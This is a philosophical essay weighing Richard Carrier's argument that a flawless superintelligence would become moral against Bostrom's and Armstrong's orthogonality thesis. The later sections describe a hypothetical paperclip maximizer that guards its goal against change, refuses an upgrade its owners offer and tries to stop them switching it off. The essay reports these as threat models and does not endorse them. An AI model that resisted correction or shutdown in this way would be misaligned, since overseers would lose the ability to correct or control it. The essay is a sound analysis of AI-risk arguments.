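# Richard Carrier's claim that a superintelligence would become moral, and the orthogonality thesis

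## Carrier's theory of moral facts and the thesis it opposes

Richard Carrier is an American historian and philosopher who defends atheism and a naturalistic ethics. He argues that a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would become moral if it reasoned without error from true facts. He thinks it would discover which values are worth having and then adopt them. Many people who study the risks of AI think instead that a machine could reason superbly and still have almost any goal, including ones that are terrible for humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this view the orthogonality thesis, and Stuart Armstrong, then his colleague at Oxford, defended it at length.

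Carrier's confidence that a superintelligence would become moral comes from his general theory of morality, which he developed mostly in arguments with Christians over whether morality needs a God. Much of his disagreement with the orthogonality thesis depends on what he means by "moral".

### What makes an imperative moral

Carrier starts from practical advice. "If you want your car to run well, you ought to change its oil" is a hypothetical imperative: an ought-statement that holds for a person on condition that the person wants a certain result. Mechanics, surgeons and engineers test such statements all the time. Moral statements, on his account, are more of the same. He made the case in "Moral Facts Naturally Exist (and Science Could Find Them)", a chapter of the anthology *The End of Christianity* (2011). Clarke (2019), in *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality*, a London doctoral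 thesis that defends the theory, sets out the chapter's core argument in four steps, which come to this:

1. Doing x will lead to A, and not doing x will lead to B.
2. If you were rational and sufficiently informed, you would want A more than B.
3. If you would want A more than B under those conditions, and only x leads to A, then you ought to do x.
4. So you ought to do x.

Carrier brings morality into this account by defining a moral imperative as a true imperative that overrides all others. The moral thing to do is therefore whatever a person ought most to do. He defends the definition by considering alternatives. Suppose someone defines morality as concern for other people's welfare, but there is something you ought to do even more. Whenever the two conflict, it is false that you ought to show concern, so this alternative morality consists partly of false statements.

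In this theory, what a person ought to do is what they would do if they reasoned without fallacy and knew the relevant facts. Clarke argues that if people "ought" to do something other than what they would do when fully rational and informed, they would do what they ought only when confused or ignorant, and the more carefully they thought, the less they would do it. Being sufficiently informed means knowing enough about one's own desires and the effects of one's actions, not being omniscient. Since people act on their strongest desire, an act is morally right when it best serves the strongest desire that a fully rational and informed version of the agent would have. Clarke labels most of these steps as probable, whereas Carrier claims a deductive proof.

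What a person would want under those conditions is a fact about their brain and the world around it, and so are the consequences of their actions. Carrier concludes that science could discover moral facts, though he faults Sam Harris and Michael Shermer, who hold a similar view, for talking as if it already had. In *Is there an objectively true morality?*, he estimates that the research would take hundreds of scientists, billions of dollars and several decades.

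The definitions also imply that an agent that recognizes its duty will care about it. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Carrier's theory contains a strong form of this view, because it defines duty as what the agent would want most on reflection. This lets him infer so quickly that a machine that knows what is right will do it.

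An early critic, Garren (2011), disputed the link between what a person ought to do and that person's own desires in *On 'Moral Facts Naturally Exist (And Science Could Find Them)' (Pt. 2)*, a post on the blog Words, Ideas, and Things. Garren accepts that morality deals in hypothetical imperatives, that a person's reasons depend on that person's psychology, and that a rational person pursues their highest-priority desires. But he thinks an "ought" needs only some goal to be meaningful, and that the goal need not be the agent's. On his view, Josephine ought not to fire her pistol into the air when she celebrates, even if none of her desires gives her a reason to stop. Carrier replied in the comments that anyone can invent countless goals, so countless contradictory oughts would be true, and that the ought tied to the agent's own desires will always outweigh the others for that agent. Before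 that, Garren had told another commenter that it looked like "a pure PR move" to relabel rational action as moral action.

Carrier's reply establishes which "ought" will motivate an agent, but not that this is what people mean by "moral". The difference matters a lot for machines. If "moral" means whatever an agent would most want after flawless reflection, then a flawless reasoner is moral more or less by definition, whether or not it would be kind or leave anyone alive.

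### Objective facts about subjective valuing

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true as a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* explains that one can deny this by holding either that moral claims are not meant to report facts, or that they are meant to but none of them is true. Carrier rejects both positions and calls himself a realist. His version grounds moral truth in what rational, informed agents would want most.

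Unlike many other realists, Carrier does not believe in stance-independent value, the value a thing would have whatever anyone thought or felt about it. In a revised version of a lecture on what moral facts are made of, he writes that if nobody values a thing, "not even God", then it has no value. He compares moral value to the scariness of an enraged bear. The same bear is scary to a human but not to Superman, so its scariness is a property of the bear and the person together. But the scariness is not just an opinion, because a human who feels no fear is still in danger.

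Carrier makes the same argument against Russ Shafer-Landau, a philosopher who holds that moral truths are non-natural and that we learn them by reasoning alone. In his example, a surgeon who wants her patient to live ought to close the wound, and the only facts needed to make that true are about flesh, thread and what the surgeon wants.

Carrier's everyday example is a person who values making money above everything else. This person, he says, is wrong about their own values, because nobody wants money except for what it brings. If pursuing money deprives them of the things they wanted it for, they ought to value it less. This is true by their own standard, whether or not they have noticed, and an outside observer could in principle discover it. Valuing is subjective, but there is an objective fact about what this person would value if they were fully informed and reasoned well.

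The example is persuasive, but it only shows that reasoning can correct an instrumental goal, which an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. The money-chaser learns that pursuing money is failing to serve a final goal, something wanted for its own sake, but the final goal doesn't change. Carrier even insists that rational persuasion has to appeal to desires a person already has, and that God would face the same limit. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could agree with all of this.

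### From human beings to every possible universe

Carrier did not always extend the theory beyond humans. In *On the Facts as We Know Them*, Carrier (2012) defended naturalistic ethics, in an argument with a Christian philosopher, against the view that moral duties are God's commands. The following year, in a post about Harris's essay contest, Carrier treated his own theory as a hypothesis about *Homo sapiens*. He told readers to set aside aliens and robots, for whom there might be different moralities. He called a wider claim about almost any conscious agent "harder to prove, but possibly true". By 2018 he was writing that moral facts would exist in some form in every possible world with people in it.

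He offered a proof in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (*Religions*, 2025). The first premise is the old definition, that true moral facts can only be the imperatives that override all others. The second is that every rational agent necessarily has some true hypothetical imperatives that override all others. He concludes that there are moral facts for every rational agent in every possible universe, with or without a God.

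Carrier sees only two ways for the second premise to fail. The first is that another kind of imperative might outrank hypothetical ones. Immanuel Kant believed that categorical imperatives, which bind people whatever they want, do this. Carrier answers that Kant could give people a motive to obey them only by appealing to their wish for a greater sense of their own worth, and that this makes them hypothetical too. The second is that a rational agent might have no goals. Carrier calls this impossible, because a rational agent must at least have the goal of being rational. From that goal he derives a wish to know what is worth preferring, and from that wish a series of further values, which he calls a value cascade.

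In a comment on the blog post that announced the paper, a reader objected that rationality is a method and not a goal. Carrier replied that the derivation can begin from any desire, since an agent needs to be rational to fulfil any desire reliably. That is a sensible answer, but it makes rationality an instrumental goal. An agent that values rationality because it helps the agent get what it already wants does not yet have a reason to want something else.

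The proof also shows less than its title might suggest to someone worried about machines. It shows that for each rational agent something takes priority over everything else, but not what that is. *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* acknowledges this openly. Carrier suggests that a rule like "cause the least unnecessary harm" holds everywhere, while a rule against murder depends on local physics, since killing people would not be wrong if it made them spring back to life in better health. But he presents these as working examples, and he concedes that excluding the possibility that only selfishness is moral requires evidence, because no definition can do it.

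Carrier draws his evidence from psychology and game theory. He argues that people who become the sort of person they hate end up hating themselves, and he cites studies that find psychopaths discontented. Game theory is the mathematics of how agents should act when each one's results depend on what the others do. Carrier reports that in computer models of repeated encounters, the best strategy starts out friendly, punishes cheats, sometimes forgives, and stops cooperating with repeat offenders. He infers that compassion and honesty, tempered by reasonableness, serve any rational agent best. But the studies are of human beings, and the models describe players who can hurt or help one another. Carrier extends these findings to every rational agent by argument, without evidence about other kinds of minds.

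### Whether different desires give different duties

The philosopher Russell Blackford (2011), in *Richard Carrier on moral ontology*, agreed with most of Carrier's account and thought Carrier's description of it as realist showed how slippery the term is. But he objected that the theory does not deliver one morality for everybody. Two fully rational people who start with different desires may each have a most rational thing to do in the same situation, but Blackford called it "a leap of faith" to assume that it is the same thing for both. He allowed that human societies will tend to arrive at similar codes, because humans share desires such as the desire for social peace.

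Carrier writes that even if every individual had different duties, each set would still be objectively true for that individual, just as a driver is both at rest relative to the car and moving relative to the road. The 2025 proof still holds on those terms. But Carrier thereby gives up the point that matters most for machines, because a machine could then ruin us by following its own objective morality.

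Carrier's argument therefore depends on his other answer, that rational agents share one root goal. He calls this goal satisfaction, his rendering of Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, by which he means contentment with one's life and with who one is. According to Carrier, people pursue money, pleasure or duty because they expect to be more satisfied that way, and this is true even of someone who would rather die than do something despicable. On his account, much the same duties follow for everyone from this goal and the needs that come with a human body and a human society, such as food, company and a working social order.

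This works better for humans than for rational agents in general. A goal broad enough to cover dying for a principle rules out little. In the comments on his 2025 announcement, Carrier says that satisfaction is necessarily the highest goal of every rationally informed agent. He also says that the particular ends that bring satisfaction can differ, and that they might for aliens and AI. He expects rational agents with different ends to reach a settlement almost every time, but says that where no settlement is possible, the rational response is "total war". The shared highest goal therefore does not produce shared duties on its own. Agents must also have similar needs or benefit from cooperating.

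### The orthogonality thesis and its two readings

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where an agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. If the thesis is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal.

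Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, holds the related view that human values are a contingent product of our history and that a mind with a different origin need not share them. His term "Friendly AI" refers to a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, and he thinks its builders would have to give it those goals on purpose.

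People use the orthogonality thesis to make two different claims. The first is that a brilliant mind could have a pointless or murderous final goal. The second is that people are likely to build such a mind. The second claim needs extra support, because a mind can be possible even if no one ever has the means or the inclination to build it.

Carrier's writings conflict with different readings of the orthogonality thesis in different places. In *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, he says that purely rational agents who could rewrite their own emotions would always choose compassion and honesty. This rules out a brilliant murderous mind, at least among perfect reasoners. In his comments on the announcement, he disputes only how likely such minds are. He accepts that exceptions are logically possible but thinks they would require a bizarre combination of facts, and he adds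 that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board, could be one. He therefore urges anyone building it to take care over its starting values, since these will limit which imperatives it can rationally adopt.

Another mismatch is that Bostrom and Armstrong make a claim about intelligence, whereas Carrier makes one about agents that reason without fallacy from true beliefs. A machine could be intelligent enough to outwit everyone and still reason fallaciously or hold false beliefs. If it had bad goals, that would not refute Carrier, but his theory would offer no assurance about what such a machine would do.

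## A machine that wants only to know what is worth wanting

In *The Objective Value Cascade*, posted on his blog on November 21, 2021, Carrier argues that a machine could reason its way from a single desire to a full set of values. He is arguing mainly against nihilism, which he takes to be the view that all values are arbitrary. People start life with desires that evolution gave them, so a nihilist can dismiss their sense that life is worthwhile as an accident of ancestry. Carrier responds by imagining a mind without those inherited desires and asking whether it would arrive at much the same values anyway.

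A mind with no desires would be no use for working out which values are worth having. Carrier compares it to the people of a planet in the film *Serenity*, who lose every desire because of a government drug and sit at their desks until they starve. Such a mind would not even care whether it ought to care about something. (He thinks a God without desires would be in the same position.) So the machine's makers have to give it at least one desire. Carrier thinks that if they want it to work out which values are worth having, they must make it want to know the answer.

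### From one desire to four

Carrier ends up with four "core" values, the first from the makers and the rest from the machine's own reasoning:

1. Knowing whether anything is worth valuing.
2. Knowledge, meaning the discovery of what is actually true.
3. Rationality, meaning the drawing of conclusions without fallacy.
4. Satisfaction, as much of it as possible.

In Carrier's argument, the machine first checks whether its existing desire, to know what is worth wanting, is rational. If it stayed inert, it would discover nothing. If it searches, it will find either that something is worth pursuing or that nothing is. Because the machine has no information yet, Carrier applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing favors one over another. Staying inert would therefore mean giving up a 50% chance of finding something it would then want. Carrier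 concludes that wanting to know is rational, and that the machine will agree that its makers were right to start it this way.

The exact odds hardly matter, since any chance above zero would justify searching if the search had no downside. The machine's agreement is also weaker support for the goal than it seems. When a commenter asked whether a machine with no goals would adopt this one on its own, Carrier said it would not, because the makers must install the goal and the machine can only endorse it afterwards. But a machine built to count pebbles could also work out that its makers had to give it that desire if they wanted their pebbles counted.

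One commenter tried to make the reasoning exact. Suppose a machine can choose whether to value tuna, but does not know whether its world contains any. It scores +1 if it values tuna and gets some, −1 if it values tuna and gets none, and 0 if it does not value tuna. At even odds, valuing tuna without checking averages zero, the same as not valuing it. A machine that checks first can value tuna only where there is some, and averages +0.5. Carrier found this too confusing to check, but the arithmetic is right. However, it assumes that the machine already prefers a higher score to a lower one, and a machine that wanted only to know things would have no such preference. The −1 also shows that a new desire can be frustrated. Carrier accepts this up to a point. He claims that a world with valuers is always better than one without, except where nobody can get anything they value.

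The steps to knowledge and rationality are the easiest to accept, since both help with almost any goal. Even if irrationality were sometimes best, an agent would need good reasoning to find out when. But being useful in this way makes them instrumental goals, while Carrier defines core values as things we value for themselves. In January 2025 a reader called Bruce told Carrier that he valued both only as far as they helped him reach his goals, and often took shortcuts, such as random sampling methods that gave him 95 percent certainty instead of 100. Carrier replied in the comments on *The Objective Value Cascade* that satisfaction is the root goal of every rational agent and that any sensible morality must allow for limits on time. On that account, the fourth value is the only new final goal in the list, and most of what follows depends on it.

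In Carrier's argument, the machine first compares a world in which it will never feel satisfaction with one in which it will. Carrier thinks it "self-evident" that the second is better, because it contains something the machine would want and enjoy. He then argues that company offers everything solitude does and more, since a machine with company can still arrange to spend time alone. He makes a similar case for compassion, which he later uses to argue that the machine would treat others well. This is good reasoning for an agent that wants satisfaction and has an option that includes everything in the alternative. But it does not explain why a machine that so far wants only to know things should want satisfaction.

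### Asking two future selves

Carrier tries to explain this with a test. Version 0 is the machine before it decides. Version 1 is a future self that neither feels happiness nor cares about it, and Version 2 is a future self that does both. Version 0 imagines asking each future self whether it would change places with the other, assuming both are fully informed and reason perfectly. Version 2 says no because it would lose things it values, while Version 1 says yes because it understands that Version 2 has access to things it lacks. So Version 0 chooses to become Version 2. It can make this choice without already caring about happiness, because it only has to predict that it will care once it can feel it.

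He compares this to deciding whether to see classical art and architecture for the first time. You can ask two future selves, one who went and one who stayed at home. The one who went recommends the trip, and the one who stayed at home has no argument against it.

Carrier relies heavily on this test. For example, he uses it to argue that we probably could not build sentient robots that like being slaves. A robot good enough to run a household would have to be rational and think for itself, so it could compare futures with more and less freedom and would see that it was worse off with less. He allows that it might still enjoy cooking and cleaning more than most people do.

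Carrier gives two accounts of how Version 1 answers, and both have a problem. In some passages it says that it would rather be Version 2. To say that, it must already want satisfaction, or at least want not to miss out, and the test was meant to justify wanting such things. In other passages Carrier says that Version 1 has no preference and no reply to Version 2's arguments, so Version 2 wins by default. But if one future self recommends its own situation and the other is indifferent, Version 0 still needs a reason to act on the recommendation.

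Version 0 wants only to know whether anything is worth valuing. If it learns that Version 2 would be glad to be Version 2, that may answer its question, but it could then report the result to its makers and stop. Carrier rules this out by saying that an objectively reasoning machine would, by definition, want to pursue anything objectively worth pursuing. This builds the strong motivational internalism of his moral theory into the idea of a rational machine. The makers could avoid the problem by also giving the machine a desire to value whatever it finds worth valuing. But that is more than curiosity, and they would still have to settle what "worth valuing" means. If it means "what some future self would be glad of", the test more or less follows, but the makers will have chosen the standard.

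This is hard to see in the art example because a human traveler already wants to have a good time. Carrier concedes that the example takes human aesthetic responses for granted, and says that the machine needs only the desire to know and the knowledge of how to make itself value things. Those requirements don't include the traveler's wish for a worthwhile trip.

Carrier himself makes the same objection to a commenter who suggested that the computer would make everyone its servant because it is nice to have people serve you. He answered, "If you have no desires, you have no desire even for 'niceness'". That is a fair reply, but it also applies to his own argument, because Version 0 has no desire for satisfaction when it chooses.

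### Bush's objection

The most detailed criticism in the comments came from Lance Bush, whom the podcast Clearer Thinking introduces as a PhD student in social psychology at Cornell University working mostly on moral psychology, metaethics and the methods of experimental philosophy. Bush, who rejects moral realism, objected to Carrier's claim that a universe containing beings who value things has objectively more worth than an empty one. He agreed that more valuing goes on in the first universe, but said it does not follow that this universe is more valuable. In his view, things are valuable to someone, just as they are taller than something, so it makes no more sense to call a universe simply "valuable" than to call an object simply "taller".

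Bush illustrated this with a universe whose inhabitants value paperclips, screaming at tables and staring at walls for their own sake, and get no happiness from them. He values none of those things, so that universe is worth no more to him than an empty one, and he asked by what standard it could be worth more.

Bush also accused Carrier of using "objective" in two senses. It is an objective fact that a machine needs some motive to answer a question. Bush thought Carrier had wrongly moved from this to a different kind of objective claim, that the machine *ought* to have that motive, whatever its goals. He also objected to the 50/50 step. Someone who knew no geometry might give even odds to the existence of square circles, but that would only reflect their ignorance.

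Carrier replied that Bush was attacking a position he does not hold. He agrees that nothing has stance-independent value, meaning value that exists apart from anyone's attitudes. His point is that subjective valuing really happens, so there is a factual difference between the first universe, where someone values things, and the second, where no one does. On his view, the machine has to work out which attitudes would bring it more outcomes that it would find desirable once it held those attitudes, and it can do this without discovering any stance-independent value.

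This reply answers part of the criticism. There can be objective facts about what a future self would prefer, and a machine could discover them without believing in any mysterious kind of value. But "more valuable" then means only that more valuing goes on, and Bush had already granted that this was true of the people who scream at tables. He had denied that it gave him any reason to want their universe, and the reply does not supply one. The machine's reason would have to come from a desire it already has, and its only desire is to know.

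In a later comment Carrier explained how the machine would deal with a value like screaming at tables. It should model a world with that value and a world without it, and ask the informed inhabitants of each whether they would rather live in the other. If neither group would, there is no objective difference between the worlds, and the machine may choose at random or by some other criterion. He thinks most aesthetic tastes are like this. A machine has no objective reason to prefer human standards of beauty to those of an alien species, though it might sensibly adopt human ones if it will live among humans.

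### Contentment by self-editing

Other commenters asked why a machine that can choose its own desires would act in the world. One suggested that an AI free to adjust its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, would give the highest score to whatever state it was already in, and so have no reason to do anything, like the people in the film *Serenity*. Carrier answered that such a machine would know it was missing out on a lot. But the machine would not count this as a loss, because its revised utility function would already give its current state the highest score.

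Calvin Coran raised a similar worry, asking why a sufficiently powerful being would not simply give itself the good feelings. Coran used Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. Nozick described it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a user of the machine has no true relationships, achievements or deep understanding, yet a hedonist must accept that this life is no worse than a real one with the same amount of pleasure.

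Carrier answered with another pair of future selves, one happy sitting alone in a tube and the other learning about the universe and creating things with other people. He said the second would refuse to swap, and the first would see that the second's life is richer once it understood that life. He thought the second life is better because of the real knowledge, friendship and love that produce the feelings. He conceded that the self in the tube has no motive to prefer such a life, but said it can recognize that it would if it had the right motives. But the sociable self can equally recognize that it would prefer the tube if it had the other's motives.

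Coran then described a self that is fully informed, perfectly happy with very little, and horrified at the thought of having more. What would show that it was mistaken? Carrier replied that the machine is looking for truths, not feelings, and would conclude early on that mere feelings have no objective value, whereas knowledge and relationships with sentient beings do. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Bush. If things have value only to someone, knowledge and relationships have value to those who care about them, and this self doesn't care about them.

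In a follow-up article about Nozick, Carrier leans the other way and writes that the causes of pleasure "only matter because of the effect". He argues that people reject the experience machine because they would be less satisfied if they knew, or even suspected, that their friends were fake. A commenter argued at length that the machine could always offer more satisfaction than real life, along with complete confidence that everything was real. Carrier answered that this would require deceiving people or destroying their ability to reason, and that no amount of sham satisfaction outweighs a little of the real kind.

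The two positions are consistent if satisfaction counts only when it would survive knowing the truth. That condition is reasonable, and it rules out Nozick's experience machine as Carrier understands it, which works by deception. But a machine that edits its own desires doesn't have to deceive itself. It can know that it is alone in a room and exactly what it is missing, and not mind. Carrier approves of edits like this. The commenter imagined someone terrified of spiders taking a pill to forget the one under the bed. Carrier replied that a rational person would turn down their reaction to spiders instead, because they would keep their knowledge and reason and could reverse the change later. A machine could turn up its liking for an empty room on the same terms.

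Carrier often appeals to the horror he says any rational person would feel at a fake life, but people's reactions vary. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports a survey by Weijers in which 54.5 percent of 82 people said that a man called Boris should choose the machine life over the real one. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that reluctance to plug in may come partly from a bias toward the life one already has. He supports this with a reversed scenario in which people learn that their present life is simulated and may choose to unplug. In any case, human horror cannot guide Carrier's machine because, as he points out, the machine starts without any such dread and is still deciding whether to have it.

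### Friendship and pebbles

Suppose the machine can give itself either a desire for friendship, which it would satisfy 10 times, or a desire to count pebbles, which it would satisfy 1,000 times. It knows this, and neither choice involves deception or damage to its reasoning.

The machine runs Carrier's test on two future selves, one that wants friendship and one that wants to count pebbles. Neither would swap lives, because the other's life lacks what it wants. By the rule Carrier gave for screaming at tables, there is no objective difference between the two, and the machine may choose at random. He would surely not accept that result for friendship.

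Counting satisfactions makes things worse for Carrier, because the pebbles provide 1,000 and friendship only 10. He could answer that a friendship satisfies more deeply than a pebble, which is true of humans, but this machine is choosing its own reactions and could make each pebble as satisfying as a friend. He could also say that counting pebbles would become tedious. But when he discusses Nozick, he says that humans tire of a repeated pleasure because evolution made them that way, and that this could in principle be rewritten. He thinks an informed person would refuse the rewrite because greater satisfactions are available elsewhere, but the machine has yet to decide whether friendship is a greater satisfaction than counting pebbles.

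Carrier also cannot repeat his argument for company over solitude, which worked because company included everything that solitude offered. Here the machine would give up 1,000 satisfactions of one kind to get 10 of another, so it needs some way of weighing them.

His best answer is probably that friendship brings more knowledge and a richer, more varied life. The machine already values knowledge, but as a means of finding out what is worth valuing, and this gives it no reason to prefer knowing a friend to knowing how many pebbles there are. A preference for richness or variety would lead it to choose friendship, as would a preference for being important to somebody, which Carrier also mentions. Most people have these preferences, which is why his ranking looks obvious. The machine does not have them yet, and if its makers add them, it no longer starts from the single desire to know.

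Even if all these steps worked, they would apply to a machine that starts with this particular desire and reasons without error. Its makers could then leave it to work out good values. That would be a remarkable result, but it would be compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since wanting to know what is worth valuing is just one possible final goal among many. Carrier's later proof, in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, is meant to show that every rational agent has this desire, whether or not the agent has noticed it. In the 2021 thought experiment, the machine has the desire because its makers wanted to know what is worth valuing, and makers who wanted something else done would have given it a different desire.

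## A machine that already has another goal

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary superintelligence whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom made it famous as an example of what the orthogonality thesis allows. It would bear people no ill will, but it could turn them into paperclips along with everything else. The machine in Carrier's thought experiment starts with almost nothing except a wish to know what is worth wanting. The paperclip maximizer already has a goal, and if Carrier is right, flawless reasoning should lead it to give that goal up.

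### Why it would keep its goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as a navigation app can find the fastest route to a hospital or to a bank the driver plans to rob. Making the app better at finding routes would not make it send the driver to the hospital instead.

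Intelligence also gives the machine a reason to protect its goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines it considering whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead of making paperclips. Since it has not yet changed its goal, it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. A future self that cares about ecosystems would make fewer, so the machine keeps its goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He expects it of agents with almost any final goal, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal in the future.

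Sometimes, though, an agent can serve its current goal by changing it. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others who can inspect its goals will trade with it. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer converts to ecosystem preservation. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer converts because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips, which was its original goal.

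Bostrom also allows that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. He mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't much like children now. Their choice resembles that of Carrier's machine, which chooses to become a self that can be happy. But Bostrom suggests that the future parents already have a wish that explains their choice, perhaps to become people who care about someone in that way or to experience raising a child, and the paperclip maximizer has no such wish.

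### Whether such a machine could exist

All this assumes that a superintelligence could have such a goal, as Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In an earlier draft, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, he says he is opposing the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine.

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

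Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designers plug into it. No computer could run AIXI. But suppose an agent with its powers wanted paperclips and set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make them. Anyone who says that no such machine is possible must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed would fail too. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary.

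Another of his arguments concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI would query the Oracle about the result of each available action, then take the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. Together they would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

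Carrier could answer that the part of the system that makes the choices knows only what it has thought to ask, so it is not the fully informed reasoner his theory describes. But the whole system would be just as dangerous to us, and his theory would offer no protection from it.

Armstrong also argues that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to keep a machine from becoming moral if they suspected that intelligence would make it so. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could actually build. He sets aside the dispute over moral realism because no experiment can currently settle it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, likewise says that the thesis concerns which agents are possible and does not imply that all moralities are equally well founded.

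### Why an argument might not move it

Yudkowsky argues more generally in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event inside it. Suppose a machine accepts some argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical machine with an extra part that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment, and this machine would reject the argument. Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds". He says that he, too, once hoped an AI left free would become virtuous on its own.

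Carrier can accept all of this. An engineer could also build a machine that rejects a sound proof in arithmetic, and the proof would still be sound. Carrier's claim covers only agents that reason without fallacy, so he can call the altered machine a faulty reasoner. But then he has to say what fallacy the paperclip maximizer commits. Wanting paperclips and therefore making them isn't self-contradictory in the way that accepting the axioms while denying a theorem is.

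In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that human values depend on our evolutionary history. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, but for most of that history no brain could understand this. Evolution instead gave animals desires for things that tended to go along with reproduction, such as fatty food, sex, allies and the discovery of important truths. Once humans could plan ahead, they planned how to get those things, and invented condoms and cookies. On this account, even love of our children and love of learning come from our particular history, and a mind with a different history need not have them.

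The origin of a desire doesn't rule out reaching it by reasoning. Carrier grants that our tastes in beauty are accidents of evolution, but he means his value cascade to show that our deepest values are not. Yudkowsky's essay raises a harder problem for him, which is that humans have learned that natural selection shaped them to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and most have not made that their goal. They judged it by the desires they already had and found it unappealing. A paperclip maximizer that learned about human morality could react in the same way.

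### What wanting paperclips leads to

Carrier's most direct argument that such a machine would become moral starts from the claim that almost any desire gives an agent a reason to want knowledge and rationality. Bostrom largely agrees, and he expects many kinds of intelligent agents to want better reasoning and more information. A paperclip maximizer would study metallurgy and economics. It would probably also study moral philosophy, to predict what people will do.

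However, the maximizer would want knowledge only insofar as it helps produce paperclips. Bostrom points out that in standard models of decision-making, information that will never affect a decision has no value. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The maximizer has even less reason to investigate whether paperclips are worth wanting. An investigation that left its goal unchanged would waste effort, and one that changed the goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Carrier needs every agent to want to know what is worth wanting, and the general usefulness of knowledge does not show that every agent would.

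Carrier's other argument starts from satisfaction, which he says is every rational agent's root goal. He argued in a comment that nobody can want dissatisfaction more than satisfaction. If someone most wanted a life with a certain amount of frustration and disorder, that life would satisfy them.

Suppose the maximizer's owners offer it an upgrade that would make it permanently content with a single paperclip, on condition that it close its factories. If satisfaction means feeling content, a machine whose root goal is satisfaction would accept. But the paperclip maximizer would refuse, just as a parent would refuse a pill that made them content while their child went hungry. If satisfaction instead means getting whatever one wants most, the maximizer does seek satisfaction, and gets it from paperclips. Carrier's claim is then true of the machine, but gives it no reason to change. Carrier also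 argues that honesty and compassion are the best means to satisfaction, but whether they are depends on how much other agents can help or harm the machine.

Carrier's household robot suggests another way a machine might abandon the goal it already has. The robot would reject slavery after comparing itself with a freer version of itself, so perhaps it would also reject a lifetime of making paperclips. Carrier thinks such a robot would have to want contentment with itself as well as rationality and knowledge, and he expects it to bargain for a fair balance of service, self-determination and free time.

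Carrier is right that capable machines would tend to want freedom, because freedom is useful for almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer would try to stop its owners from switching it off. But it would want freedom to make paperclips, and becoming free of that goal would not help it make them. A robot whose final goal was to serve a family would judge its possible future selves by how well each served the family, and the one with its own interests and time off might well serve it worse. Carrier gets a different answer because his robot judges its futures by how well off it would be. He assumes this when he says that a good household robot must want contentment with itself. Such a robot needs to plan well and know the family's habits, but it is not clear why it would need to want contentment with itself.

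### Intelligent but not rational

Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligent" and "rational" mean. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because by intelligence he means skill at planning, which the man could still have. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a superintelligence might lack the faculty for understanding them and still be extremely powerful.

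Carrier holds that a rational agent also asks whether its goals are worth having. By that standard, the paperclip maximizer is intelligent but not rational, so it is not a counterexample to his claim about rational agents. But his stated definition of "rational" requires only that a conclusion follow from true premises without fallacy, and the paperclip maximizer can reason that way. The requirement to question one's goals comes from the first value in his cascade, the desire to know what is worth valuing, and the maximizer's makers did not give it that desire.

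Moral realists who believe in stance-independent value can object to the orthogonality thesis that pleasure is worth pursuing whatever anyone wants, and that a superintelligence would discover this in much the way it discovers mathematical truths. A fully rational machine would then pursue pleasure instead of paperclips, just as Parfit's man would start to worry about Tuesdays if he were fully rational. On this view, the machine could learn that it had been mistaken about what matters. Carrier cannot use this objection, because the machine he describes can learn only what it would value under other conditions.

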